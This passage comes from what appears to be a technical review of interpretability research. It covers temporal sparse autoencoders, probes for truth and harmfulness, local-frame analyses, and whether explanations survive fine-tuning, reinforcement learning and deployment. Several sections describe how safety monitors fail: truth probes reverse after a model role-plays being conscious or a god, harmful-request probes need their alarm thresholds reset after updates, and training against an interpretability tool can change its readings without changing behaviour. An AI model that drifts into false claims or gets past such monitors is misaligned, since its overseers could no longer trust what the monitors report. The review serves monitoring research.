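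The preceding 500 tokens accounted for up to 80 per cent of the variance of the current activation. By chance, 500 random directions would capture only about 22 per cent of a random activation in 2,304 dimensions, the width of Gemma-2-2B.

These measurements are good evidence against independence and constant sparsity, but they don't show that the directions change. A fixed dictionary could produce the same pattern if some entries stayed active over many words and more entries were active later in the text.

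### Separating what persists from what is new

Lubana and colleagues propose a method called Temporal Feature Analysis, which divides each activation into a part related to the earlier text and a part that is new:

$$x_t \approx D z_t^{\text{pred}} + D z_t^{\text{new}}.$$

An attention layer builds the predictable code $z_t^{\text{pred}}$ from earlier positions, and an ordinary SAE encodes the rest of the activation. Only the SAE's code has to be sparse. "Predictable" is slightly inaccurate, because the current activation helps choose which earlier positions the attention layer uses.

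On Gemma-2-2B, the method explained 73 to 79 per cent of the variance, depending on the type of text, about the same as TopK and BatchTopK SAEs. The predictable part made up 74 to 81 per cent of the reconstruction, measured by vector length, but explained only 11 to 17 per cent of the variance by itself. The predictable part is therefore large but changes slowly, and the new part accounts for most of the change from word to word.

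The two codes also capture different information. Lubana and colleagues split the activations' changes over time into a slow half and a fast half, then measured how similar each code was to each half on a scale from 0 to 1. The predictable code scored 0.75 with the slow half, while standard SAEs scored 0.35 to 0.37. In stories with clearly marked events, words from the same event had much more similar predictable codes than words from different events. Standard SAEs mostly grouped words by spelling, so "and" had similar codes wherever it appeared.

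Another test used relations that exist only within one text. Lubana and colleagues assigned familiar words such as "apple" and "car" to the points of a graph, then gave the model a list of words produced by a random walk between neighbouring points. After enough words, the model's predictions followed the graph, and its activations reflected the graph's layout. The predictable code showed this layout clearly, while standard SAEs recovered only part of it. Replacing the last word's representation with that of another point changed the predictions as expected for four of nine points. None of the other codes allowed this edit. A dictionary entry labelled "apple" can't record which words are next to "apple" in the graph, because they change with every graph.

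These results favour a description that takes earlier text into account, but they don't require a separate dictionary for every context. Both codes use the same dictionary $D$, but each mainly uses different entries, about 2,000 for the predictable code and 8,000 for the new one. The predictable code is harder to read as a list because many of its entries are active at once and together they vary in only about 20 to 30 effective dimensions. Its path through those dimensions may be more informative than any single entry.

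The method itself assumes that the new part is independent over time. It also works less well late in the network. In a late layer of a Llama model, the new part accounted for most of the reconstruction, and Lubana and colleagues suggest that standard SAEs may have the right assumptions there.

*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) makes a smaller change. It reserves a fifth of the dictionary for slow features and adds a loss term that encourages these features to have similar activations at neighbouring tokens and different activations in unrelated texts. The remaining entries encode what the slow ones miss. Once trained, this SAE computes each code from the current activation alone, as a standard SAE does.

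On Gemma-2-2B, this SAE explained 75 per cent of the variance, compared with 75 and 76 per cent for two standard types. Its slow features changed more smoothly, but this is weak evidence about the model because the loss rewards smoothness. Two other results are more informative. Simple classifiers could identify a question's subject better from this SAE's codes, and steering with the slow features produced more coherent text. Bhalla and colleagues also joined a biology question, a letter by Darwin, an article on *Animal Farm* and a mathematics question, and found that different features became active in each passage. Some stayed active after the subject changed, perhaps because the model still held information from the earlier passage.

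One fixed list can capture content that changes slowly if training encourages it to, but the list depends on the timescale that researchers choose. Bhalla and colleagues also trained a version that compared each token with a random earlier one instead of its immediate neighbour. With this version, classifiers were 11 percentage points better at telling which text a token came from and 10 points worse at identifying its part of speech.

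### A probe that reverses during a conversation

A feature can stay on the list and still become misleading. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied this with probes for factual truth in Gemma 3 27B, a chat model from Google. They gave the model yes-or-no questions with each possible answer filled in, and trained a probe to tell from the activation at the word "Yes" or "No" whether the answer was true. If $\phi(q,a)$ is the probe's score for answer $a$ to question $q$, the margin is

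$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \big[\phi(q_i, a_i^{+}) - \phi(q_i, a_i^{-})\big],$$

where $a_i^{+}$ is the true answer and $a_i^{-}$ the false one. For a single question, scores of 2 for the true answer and −1 for the false one give a margin of 3. If the scores later become −1 and 1, the margin is −2 and the probe prefers the false answer.

Lampinen and colleagues trained a probe on questions with no earlier text, and it separated true and false answers cleanly. When they told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two wrong answers, the margin became negative, meaning the probe now scored false answers above true ones. The probe might have been tracking the answer the model was expected to give, which is normally the true one. The researchers therefore trained another probe on examples both with and without the opposite-day instruction, to find a direction that worked in both cases.

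Even this probe reversed during longer conversations. In one, the model discussed whether it was conscious. In another, it made claims about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually described itself as a god. By the end of each conversation, the margin was negative for questions about its topic but roughly unchanged for general science questions.

The model's own answers changed in a similar way. Its accuracy fell from 86.4 to 36.4 per cent on the consciousness questions, from 77.8 per cent to zero on the chakra questions, and only from 99 to 95 per cent on general factual questions.

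Replaying a script written by another model had a similar effect to a live exchange. When a script had two copies of a model argue for and against their own consciousness, the probe's readings switched back and forth with the speaker. Clearly fictional stories had much less effect. A final exchange in which the model criticised its earlier claims about chakras partly restored the margin. Lampinen and colleagues think that the model was playing a role and that its underlying knowledge had not changed.

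The activations for particular claims moved to the other side of the same direction. If the direction had simply reversed its meaning, the probe should have failed on the science questions too, but it didn't. A feature dictionary could therefore keep the direction, but "the current role treats this as true" might be a better label than "this is true".

The steering results are harder to reconcile with a direction having a fixed meaning. Lampinen and colleagues found another direction, at the token just before the answer, that pushed the model towards "Yes" when there was no earlier text. The same direction pushed it towards "No" after the chakra conversation, but after the consciousness conversation it had much the same effect as with no earlier text. Nobody has established what caused the reversal, and the truth probe used a different direction, so this result doesn't explain the probe's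 failure.

A probe's accuracy on short texts is therefore poor evidence that it will detect falsehoods in a long conversation. Testing it on general facts during that conversation isn't enough either, because the probes failed on the topic under discussion. The study covers only a few, often extreme, conversations, so it doesn't show how common such reversals are. The reversals were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-weight Gemma model and largely absent in the 4-billion-weight one, which might be because the smallest model is worse at using context. This pattern gives no reason to expect the problem to disappear in larger models.

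### Local frames and the routes between them

If one dictionary doesn't work everywhere, researchers could use a different description for each kind of context and translate between them. *A Gauge Theory of Superposition* (Javidnia, 2026) develops this idea by grouping activations into clusters and giving each cluster a local frame, a small set of axes for describing its activations. The "gauge" in the title is the choice of these axes. A rule called a transport converts coordinates in one frame into coordinates in a neighbouring one.

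Javidnia describes three obstacles to joining the local descriptions into one. One is overload, where a cluster has more active features than the model's predictions can keep apart:

$$J = \frac{k_{\text{active}}}{R_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad R_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\operatorname{Tr} G)^2}{\operatorname{Tr}(G^2)}.$$

Here $k_{\text{active}}$ is roughly the number of active features, and the matrix $G$ measures how strongly the predictions respond to each feature and each pair of features. If the predictions respond equally to 20 independent directions and to nothing else, $R_{\text{eff}}$ is 20. A cluster with 40 active features then has $J = 2$.

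The second obstacle is mismatch, where two ways of translating between neighbouring frames give different results. The third is path dependence, where the translation of a feature depends on the route through the clusters.

A small example shows how path dependence arises. Suppose activations have three coordinates. Cluster A varies only in the first and second, B only in the second and third, and C only in the first and third. Each cluster fills a plane, and any two planes share one axis. We can carry a direction from one plane to the next by turning the plane about the shared axis:

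- Start in A with $(1, 0, 0)$.
- Turn A's plane onto B's about the second axis. The direction becomes $(0, 0, -1)$.
- Turn B's plane onto C's about the third axis. The direction stays at $(0, 0, -1)$.
- Turn C's plane back onto A's about the first axis. The direction becomes $(0, 1, 0)$.

The same turns take $(0, 1, 0)$ to $(-1, 0, 0)$, so the loop rotates A's plane by 90 degrees. Someone who carried the label "cooking" around the loop would attach it to a different feature at the end.

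### What the measurements found

Javidnia took about 200,000 activations from the middle of Llama 3.2 3B while the model processed prose, web pages and code. He divided them into 128 clusters and gave each cluster a frame of 32 axes, chosen to capture as much of its variation as possible. The full activation space has 3,072 dimensions.

He estimated the transport $Q$ between two neighbouring clusters from activations near their border. He then compared it with a proxy $P$, which he calculated from the overlap between the two sets of axes. Both are rotations, possibly combined with a reflection. With $k = 32$ axes, the mismatch is

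$$D_{\text{shear}} = \frac{\lVert Q - P\rVert_F}{2\sqrt{k}},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The average was 0.20, which is what one would get if $Q$ and $P$ differed by a turn of about 23 degrees in every plane. Javidnia cautions that this is a mismatch relative to his chosen proxy, and not an absolute difference in meaning.

For path dependence, he multiplied the discrepancies $P^\top Q$ around each loop to get a matrix $h$, and measured its distance from the identity matrix $I$:

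$$D_{\text{hol}} = \frac{\lVert h - I\rVert_F}{\sqrt{2k}}.$$

A score of 0 means no rotation is left over, and a random rotation scores about 1. The average for Llama was 0.554, equivalent to a turn of about 46 degrees in every plane. When Javidnia replaced the local axes with random ones, the average rose to 1.002. The local axes are therefore much more consistent than random ones, but far from perfectly so.

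| Measurement | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters where some interference is provably unavoidable, out of 40 | 35 | 38 | 40 |
| Correlation between overload and measured interference | 0.63 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Median mismatch | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Average path dependence | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

The proof that some interference is unavoidable resembles the proof of the Welch bound. The overload index $J$ is less reliable because it tracks measured interference in Llama but not in the other two models.

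Some of the measured path dependence probably comes from poorly estimated transports. When Javidnia kept only the best-determined transports, average path dependence fell from 0.554 to 0.456, but the number of loops also fell from 84 to 17.

A more serious problem with the definition of path dependence is that a loop's score can depend on an arbitrary choice of axes. $Q$ converts A's coordinates into B's and $P^\top$ converts them back, so $P^\top Q$ uses A's axes. The discrepancy for the next step uses B's axes, so multiplying the two mixes coordinate systems. Suppose three clusters have two axes each, and each step has a discrepancy of 30 degrees in the same direction, for a total of 90 degrees. Reversing one axis in one cluster still describes the same plane, but it turns that cluster's 30 degrees into −30, so the total becomes 30. The mismatch score doesn't have this problem, because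 reversing an axis changes $Q$ and $P$ in the same way.

### Whether a leftover rotation rules out one dictionary

Even a correctly measured rotation would not rule out a global dictionary. In the example with three planes, the directions $(1, 0, 0)$, $(0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1)$ describe every activation exactly, and each can keep the same meaning throughout. The rotation appears only because the transport matches every direction in A with one in B, although their planes share only one axis. In a global dictionary, A's first feature would be inactive in B.

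The same point applies to Llama, because all its clusters lie in the same 3,072-dimensional space. If every frame had 3,072 axes, converting between two frames would be an ordinary change of coordinates. With enough data, $Q$ and $P$ would then be equal, leaving no rotation. The leftover rotation thus depends on reducing each frame to 32 axes. One could also combine all the local frames into a single list of $128 \times 32 = 4{,}096$ directions, which is smaller than many SAE dictionaries. This list could describe everything the local frames do, though its codes might not be unique and its entries might not be meaningful.

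Javidnia says that the rotation rules out a consistent choice of axes only for the transports he estimated, given his proxy. Those transports are also linear, and more flexible ones might fit better.

His mismatch results still show that, for small local descriptions, comparing two sets of axes doesn't reliably predict how coordinates in one correspond to coordinates in the other, even for activations on the border between the clusters. Researchers who label directions in a small frame fitted to prose therefore can't safely transfer each label to the closest match in code without checking what that direction does there.

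## Whether an explanation survives further training and deployment

A model's representations can shift during a conversation while its weights stay the same. Developers also change the weights before and after release, and any of these changes could make an earlier explanation wrong.

### What changes, and how often

Training usually has several stages. In pretraining, developers start with random weights and adjust them until the model predicts ordinary text well, which produces a base model. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. Distillation is a kind of supervised fine-tuning in which a stronger model writes those answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the ones that earn a reward more likely.

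The changes continue after release. A developer may replace the model with a new version or keep fine-tuning it on new tasks. The developer may also compress the model by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which alters most weights slightly. Some developers may route requests, for example by sending easy ones to a small model and hard ones to a large one. Routing changes no weights, but an explanation of the large model then covers only some of the answers users receive.

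Leading models don't keep the lead for long. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of language models' performance, for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* adds that the top model has changed 17 times since February 2024, with a median lead of about seven weeks. The DeepMind researchers who looked for one circuit in Chinchilla spent months on it. At that pace, researchers would usually finish explaining the leading model after another had overtaken it. Their explanation would still be true of the older model, which may remain in use.

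### Freezing the dictionary

To follow a feature through training, researchers have to recognise it at every checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights saved at one moment. Training a new SAE for each checkpoint makes this difficult, because SAEs order their entries arbitrarily and learn partly different features even from the same activations. One solution is to train a single SAE, freeze it and apply it to every checkpoint. If $\bar a_f(t)$ is the average activation of feature $f$ at checkpoint $t$, its drift from the first checkpoint to the last is

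$$\Delta_f = \bar a_f(T) - \bar a_f(0).$$

A positive drift means that training strengthened the feature, and a negative one means that training weakened it.

An SAE frozen on the starting model has no dictionary entry for a feature that the model learns later. Suppose each activation vector has three coordinates, but the starting model uses only the first two, so the dictionary contains $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$. Fine-tuning then adds a feature along $(0.6, 0, 0.8)$. When this feature is active with strength 1, the frozen SAE assigns 0.6 to the first old feature and leaves $(0, 0, 0.8)$ as reconstruction error. A researcher would see a familiar feature and a larger error, but neither would show what the new feature means.

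A frozen dictionary can fail completely when applied across the whole of pretraining. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) compares dictionaries for the matrix that produces Pythia-160M's next-token scores. A dictionary fitted to the end of pretraining failed on early checkpoints. Training 32 separate SAEs, one per checkpoint, reconstructed each version of the matrix but needed many more active entries and gave no common list of features. Dictionaries trained on all the checkpoints together gave a common list but needed separate encoder and decoder weights for each checkpoint.

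### Training one dictionary on several models

A crosscoder applies the same idea to activations. It is an SAE that reads activations from two or more models, or from several checkpoints of one model, and rebuilds them all from one shared code. For an original model $O$ and a tuned model $T$ with activations $a^{O}$ and $a^{T}$ on the same text, the code $f$ and the reconstructions are

$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{O}a^{O} + W_{\text{enc}}^{T}a^{T} + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat a^{i} = W_{\text{dec}}^{i} f + b_{\text{dec}}^{i}.$$

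Each entry $k$ has one decoder direction per model, $w_k^{O}$ and $w_k^{T}$. The usual loss adds the reconstruction errors to a sparsity penalty:

$$L = \sum_{i=O,T}\lVert a^{i} - \hat a^{i}\rVert^2 + \beta \sum_k f_k\big(\lVert w_k^{O}\rVert + \lVert w_k^{T}\rVert\big).$$

The lengths of the two directions indicate which model uses the feature. A common score is the tuned model's share of the total length, so 0.5 means both models use the feature equally and 1 means only the tuned model uses it. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) similarly compares pretraining checkpoints to find when features for grammar and other aspects of language emerge and settle.

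Crosscoders can name new features, but they can also make old ones look new. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) traces two such faults to the sparsity penalty. The loss above has two properties that can produce them. Suppose a concept has the same direction in both models, with strength 1 in the tuned model and 0.2 in the original, and let $\beta = 0.4$. If the crosscoder rebuilds an amount $c$ of the concept in the original model, the part of the loss that depends on $c$ is

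$$(0.2 - c)^2 + 0.4c = 0.04 + c^2,$$

which is lowest at $c = 0$. The crosscoder therefore gives the original model no direction for this concept and scores it as entirely new.

The other property is that the loss doesn't discourage duplicates. If a concept has strength 1 in both models, a single shared entry adds $2\beta$ to the loss, and so do two separate entries that each serve one model. A BatchTopK crosscoder favours the shared entry because it uses one of the limited places instead of two. With this version, *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts* still found features specific to a chat model, including ones for false information, personal questions and several kinds of refusal. So at least some of the apparent novelty is probably real.

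### What reinforcement learning changes

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, followed Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model, through 600 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. They saved 13 checkpoints, trained one TopK SAE (12,288 entries, 32 active at a time) on activations from all of them, and then froze it. Because its training data included the later checkpoints, the SAE could learn features that were absent at the start.

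The overlap with the starting model, meaning the number of features active in both models divided by the number active in either, fell steadily from 1.0 to 0.716. Du and colleagues call this a turnover of about 28 per cent, but the share of features that dropped out is smaller. Two sets of 32 features with that overlap have about 27 in common, so about five of the 32, or one in six, changed.

The changes were largest near the output of the 28-layer model. The biggest drift of any feature was 0.013 at layers 6 and 13, 0.032 at layer 24 and 0.060 at layer 27. Most of the features that grew stronger respond to formatting or to how an answer is organised, such as the start of a new step. Features for the things and units in a problem grew weaker.

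Du and colleagues tested the strengthened features by adding their directions to the starting model's activations. The share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0 to 19.2 per cent, compared with 17.5 per cent after reinforcement learning. Accuracy regardless of format rose only from 27.5 to 33.3 per cent, which is within the margin of error, so the features seem to control mainly how the model presents its answers. Accuracy regardless of format rose more with longer training, reaching about 41 per cent after another 2,000 steps, compared with 30 per cent for the base model in the same test.

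These results are good evidence that some formatting features changed, but weaker evidence that little else did. The SAE left 52 per cent of the variance unexplained at the start and 54 per cent at the end, so features could appear or disappear in the unexplained half without affecting the overlap. The nearly constant error is only weak evidence of stability, because an SAE trained on every checkpoint should fit them all about equally well. The SAE was also trained only on activations from the last token of each prompt, before the model began its answer, so it may describe the reasoning itself less well.

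### Few new features and steady turnover

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, used crosscoders to compare reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. They trained two base models, Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B, both ways on the same data. Most features scored close to 0.5, meaning the base and tuned models shared them. Supervised fine-tuning produced many features with scores above 0.8, while reinforcement learning produced few extreme scores. A crosscoder trained on the base model and both tuned models together showed the same difference.

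The crosscoder's loss can make shared features look new, so the count of new features after supervised fine-tuning may be too high. The difference between the two training methods is more reliable than the count because both went through the same analysis, but the error may not affect them equally. If supervised fine-tuning strengthens old features more than the other method does, the crosscoder will misclassify more of them as new.

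Shi and colleagues also trained a separate crosscoder for each of five checkpoints and listed the 50 features most specific to the tuned model. Under supervised fine-tuning, the lists shared many entries. Under reinforcement learning, lists from neighbouring checkpoints shared almost none until late in training, which they interpret as continuous turnover.

The evidence for this turnover is weak. Shi and colleagues note that an entry in one crosscoder needn't correspond to the entry with the same number in another. If the numbering were completely arbitrary, two lists of 50 from a dictionary of 16,384 entries would share only 0.15 entries on average, even if the model had not changed. The large overlap under supervised fine-tuning suggests that the numbering was not completely arbitrary, but small errors in the scores can still change the lists. For example, if two features score 0.95 and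 0.90 after supervised fine-tuning, and two others score 0.56 and 0.55 after reinforcement learning, an error of 0.02 in one score can reverse the order of the second pair but not the first. Turnover among features that are all nearly shared may therefore be mostly noise.

Even if the turnover is real, the model may have few new features. It can keep nearly all its directions and use them at different times and strengths. Du and colleagues' overlap measures this kind of change, because their dictionary stays fixed while the active entries vary. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, describes a similar result by Galichin and colleagues (2026) for the Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families. Features from the base models remained relevant in the chat models but were active in different patterns. After such an update, researchers may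 be able to keep the dictionary, but they must remeasure when each feature is active.

### How large a change looks depends on the measure

In Chopra (2026), *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, two measures of the same change disagree sharply. Chopra fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small chat model, separately on four tasks. He used SAEs trained on the starting model and kept them frozen. He then measured the cosine similarity between the old and new activations, and between their SAE codes. These are the results for the largest SAEs, with about 262,000 entries:

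| Task | Activations, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Codes, layer 7 | Codes, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference between sentences | 0.996 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.999 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.873 |

Training used 2,000 examples for each of the first three tasks but only 50 for the last. The late layer changed most, as in Du and colleagues' study.

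Chopra concludes that stable activations hide a large change in meaning. High cosine similarity between activations can hide an important change. For example, the vectors $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$ have a cosine similarity of 0.98, although the second coordinate has reversed sign, and that coordinate could determine whether the model refuses a request.

But the codes can exaggerate a change. Chopra's SAEs set an entry to zero whenever it falls below a learned threshold. If the threshold is 1 and fine-tuning lowers an entry from 1.02 to 0.98, the code changes from 1.02 to 0 even though the activation has barely changed. So neither measure shows how much of an explanation has become false. To find out, researchers have to test whether the features still have the same effects.

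Chopra also reports that fine-tuning disturbed features unrelated to the task. At layer 22, he examined the ten most disturbed features for each unusual direction of change, which gave ten features after training on sentence inference and 20 after training on mathematics. Four of the ten and five of the 20 were features for computer code. These samples are enough to show that side effects occur, but too small to show how common they are.

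### Whether circuits persist

*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) examines attention heads instead of features. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions and searched for a circuit in each version of the model. For every head, the search learns a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much of the head's activation comes from an altered question. These numbers are optimized to change the answer as intended while altering few heads.

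The original circuit had 297 of the model's 576 heads. About 52 per cent of these heads remained in the circuit after supervised fine-tuning, and about 68 per cent remained after reinforcement learning. In the runs that scored highest on the new task, 59.0 and 72.5 per cent remained, respectively, after two passes through the data.

Circuits this large share many heads by chance. After supervised fine-tuning, the circuit had about 265 heads, and a random set of that size would contain 46 per cent of the original circuit. A random set as large as the reinforcement-learning circuit would contain 51 per cent. The supervised fine-tuning circuit therefore overlaps with the original only slightly more than a random set would, while the reinforcement-learning circuit clearly overlaps more. The near-chance overlap after supervised fine-tuning doesn't prove that training destroyed the mechanism, because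 repeated searches can find different circuits in an unchanged model. Researchers need to know how much the circuit varies between searches on the original model before they can attribute a difference to training.

It is also unclear whether reinforcement learning preserved the circuit or restored it. Rojas Nunez and colleagues say they started reinforcement learning from the fine-tuned model, but their training curves show both methods starting from full overlap with the original circuit. Their study covers one model and leaves out its MLP layers.

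They found that the model's outputs differed more from the original model's after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning, even though reinforcement learning changed the circuit less. Comparing outputs is therefore not a reliable way to tell whether a circuit has survived.

### Tools that still work on the tuned model

Some explanations stay useful for longer than these measurements might suggest. Tsatsos trained probes to detect harmful requests in four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and a distilled reasoning model. He measured their accuracy by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The direction from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the kind of prompts he trained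 on, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on prompts from other sources.

A probe can still work after a rotation, because it measures only the part of an activation that lies along its own direction. If a successor's activations on harmful and harmless prompts differ along a direction 30 degrees from the old probe's, the probe still detects $\cos 30° \approx 87$ per cent of that difference. In the distilled models, the probes kept 88 to 98 per cent of the separation between the two kinds of prompt, more than the 82 to 86 per cent predicted from the rotations alone.

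AUC doesn't show whether a monitor can keep its old threshold. Suppose harmless prompts score 1, harmful ones score 3, and the monitor raises an alarm above 2. If an update adds 2 to every score, AUC is still perfect, but the monitor raises an alarm for every harmless prompt. The probes also flagged 29 to 42 per cent of one set of harmless prompts that sound alarming, so they were partly responding to the appearance of harm, a fault that transfer couldn't fix.

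For Tsatsos's largest models, both the base model and its successors ran with 4-bit weights, so the experiment doesn't test whether a probe trained on a full-precision model works after compression.

Whether a probe still works after further training can also depend on which position in the text it reads. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested probes that detect information about who wrote a text. Probes trained on base models worked nearly as well on the final models when they read activations from the text itself. At the last position, where the answer forms, even new probes trained on the final models recovered less of this information than probes recovered from the base models in four of six model families. A probe can therefore show that a model still represents a fact even when the model has become worse at using it.

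Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on a base model often work on its chat version too. Tsatsos describes tests by Kissane and colleagues (2024), who replaced a chat model's activations with an SAE's reconstructions and measured how much of the model's performance survived. On Mistral-7B, an SAE trained on the base model preserved 98.85 per cent, and one trained on the chat model preserved 99.01 per cent. But on the first version of Gemma 2B, the base model's SAE reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly.

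*DLM-Scope* (2026) reports a similar test on Dream-7B, a model that fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. SAEs trained on the base model worked about as well in the tuned model as SAEs trained on the tuned model itself, except at the deepest layer. Together with the drift that Du et al. and Chopra measured, this suggests that late layers need checking first. This is only a tendency, so a safety-relevant feature could still change in an early layer.

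### What to redo after an update

A developer could watch for signs that an explanation is going out of date while training is still under way. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, did something close to this. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. Before fine-tuning, they found directions for seven traits, including honesty and power-seeking. At each checkpoint $k$, they ran the model on 115 neutral prompts and measured how far its average activation $\bar h$ had moved along each direction $d_j$:

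$$\Delta s_j^{(k)} = \big(\bar h^{(k)} - \bar h^{(0)}\big)\cdot d_j.$$

They used these seven numbers to predict how often the model would give misaligned answers. On 468 checkpoints from datasets they had not used to build it, the monitor missed 1.8 per cent of the dangerous checkpoints and raised a false alarm on 2.0 per cent of the safe ones.

The amount of movement alone did not reliably indicate misalignment. Two runs of a Llama model moved equally far along the main direction of drift, but one gave misaligned answers 4 per cent of the time and the other 29 per cent. Harmless fine-tuning could also cause substantial drift. When Nghiem and colleagues trained all the weights instead of a small adapter, the movement reached its full size within ten steps, so it could no longer be used to track how far the misalignment had progressed. They recommend using the monitor to decide when to run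 behavioural tests and recalibrating it when the model or training method changes.

Developers might also try to keep an explanation valid by limiting what training can change. *From Weights to Features* (Ning, Xue and colleagues, 2026) does this with a frozen SAE to stop models from forgetting old tasks. Its loss penalises drift in features that should stay the same and encourages change in features that the new task uses. But training against an interpretability tool can change the tool's readings without producing the intended change in the model's behaviour. Developers who use this method therefore need a separate test of whether the explanation still holds.

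After an update, the work needed depends on what the explanation claims:

| Claim | Test on the updated model | When to redo the work |
|---|---|---|
| A probe detects a property | Apply it to labelled examples, with the threshold and text position in actual use | Its errors increase |
| A dictionary describes the activations | Compare its error at each layer with that of an SAE trained on the updated model | The new SAE is clearly better |
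| A feature has a particular meaning | Read new texts that activate it, and steer the model with it | The texts or effects no longer fit the label |
| A circuit produces a behaviour | Run the old circuit by itself in the updated model | It reproduces the behaviour less well |
| The model has no harmful feature of some kind | Search the updated model again | After every update that changes the weights |

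The first four tests take much less work than starting again, because researchers already know what to look for. Each one needs a baseline from the original model.

A claim that something is absent has no such shortcut. A dictionary trained only on the old model could miss a new feature, and passing all the old tests would show only that the old features still work. A crosscoder can suggest candidate new features, and researchers can then check whether the same directions already existed in the original model. They also have to check how much of the updated model's activations the crosscoder leaves unexplained, because a new feature could be there.

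## How much of a model's computation current explanations cover

The same explanation can score above 90 per cent on one measure of coverage and below 10 per cent on another. Some test how closely an explanation rebuilds the model's activations, or how well the model predicts text when it runs on the rebuilt activations. Others estimate how much of the influence on an output passes through known features, or count how often an analysis succeeds.

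### Variance, loss and training compute

Variance explained compares the reconstruction error with the total variation of the activations around their average $\bar x$:

$$\text{variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t \lVert x_t - \hat x_t\rVert^2}{\sum_t \lVert x_t - \bar x\rVert^2}.$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and guessing the average every time scores 0. This measure gives most weight to the directions where activations vary most, which aren't always the ones that matter most in the model's computation. Delisle and Tan's near-perfect scores were misleading for this reason.

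Loss recovered measures what the model can still do. A language model's loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Researchers replace the activations at one layer with an SAE's reconstructions and measure the new loss. They compare it with the original loss and with the loss after setting the whole layer to zero:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{model}}}.$$

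Suppose the original loss is 2, the loss with the SAE is 3, and the loss with the layer set to zero is 13. The SAE then recovers $10/11$, or 91 per cent.

The score is high mainly because the baseline, with a loss of 13, is so weak. Even a model that gives 50,000 possible tokens equal probability has a lower loss, $\ln 50{,}000 \approx 10.8$. Measured against a crude model with a loss of 5, the same SAE would recover only 67 per cent. With the SAE in place, the typical probability of the correct token falls from 13.5 to 5.0 per cent.

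Converting the loss into training compute shows how much ability the model has lost. Training lowers the loss more and more slowly, so a small increase can cancel a large part of it. Suppose the loss depends on compute $C$ as

$$L = 1.5 + A\,C^{-0.15},$$

where 1.5 is the loss that no amount of training removes. A loss of 3 is three times as far above this minimum as a loss of 2, so it corresponds to $3^{1/0.15} \approx 1{,}500$ times less compute. By this standard, the SAE that recovers 91 per cent of the loss has undone nearly all of the training.

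The constants in that example are illustrative, but researchers can measure the same thing on a real training run. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, report the "pretraining compute recovered", which is how far through training the original model was when its loss matched the reconstructed model's. They cite 10 per cent for an SAE with 16 million entries that replaces a single layer of GPT-4. Explaining the whole model would require a reconstruction at every layer, and the errors would probably add up.

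The SAE may still have captured more than a tenth of GPT-4's features, many of them slightly inaccurately, because a small error in every feature could raise the loss as much as missing a few features entirely. The figure is a good reason not to treat the reconstructed model as a substitute for the original, but it is weak evidence about whether a particular feature is real.

### Building an attribution graph

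An SAE lists the features in an activation without showing how one feature leads to another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trace these steps with a transcoder. An SAE rebuilds an activation from itself, but a transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, so it can take the layer's place. In their cross-layer version, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature strengths $a^\ell$ and the predicted MLP output $\hat y^\ell$ are

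$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell x^\ell), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell} a^{\ell'}.$$

JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training penalises the difference between $\hat y^\ell$ and the real output $y^\ell$, as well as the number and strength of active features.

Replacing every MLP layer in this way produces a replacement model, which keeps the original attention layers. Ameisen and colleagues built one with 10 million features for an 18-layer research model. Its most likely next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of test prompts. They tested only prompts where the original model predicted the correct token with a probability below 80 per cent. This excludes the easiest predictions, so the match on ordinary text could be better.

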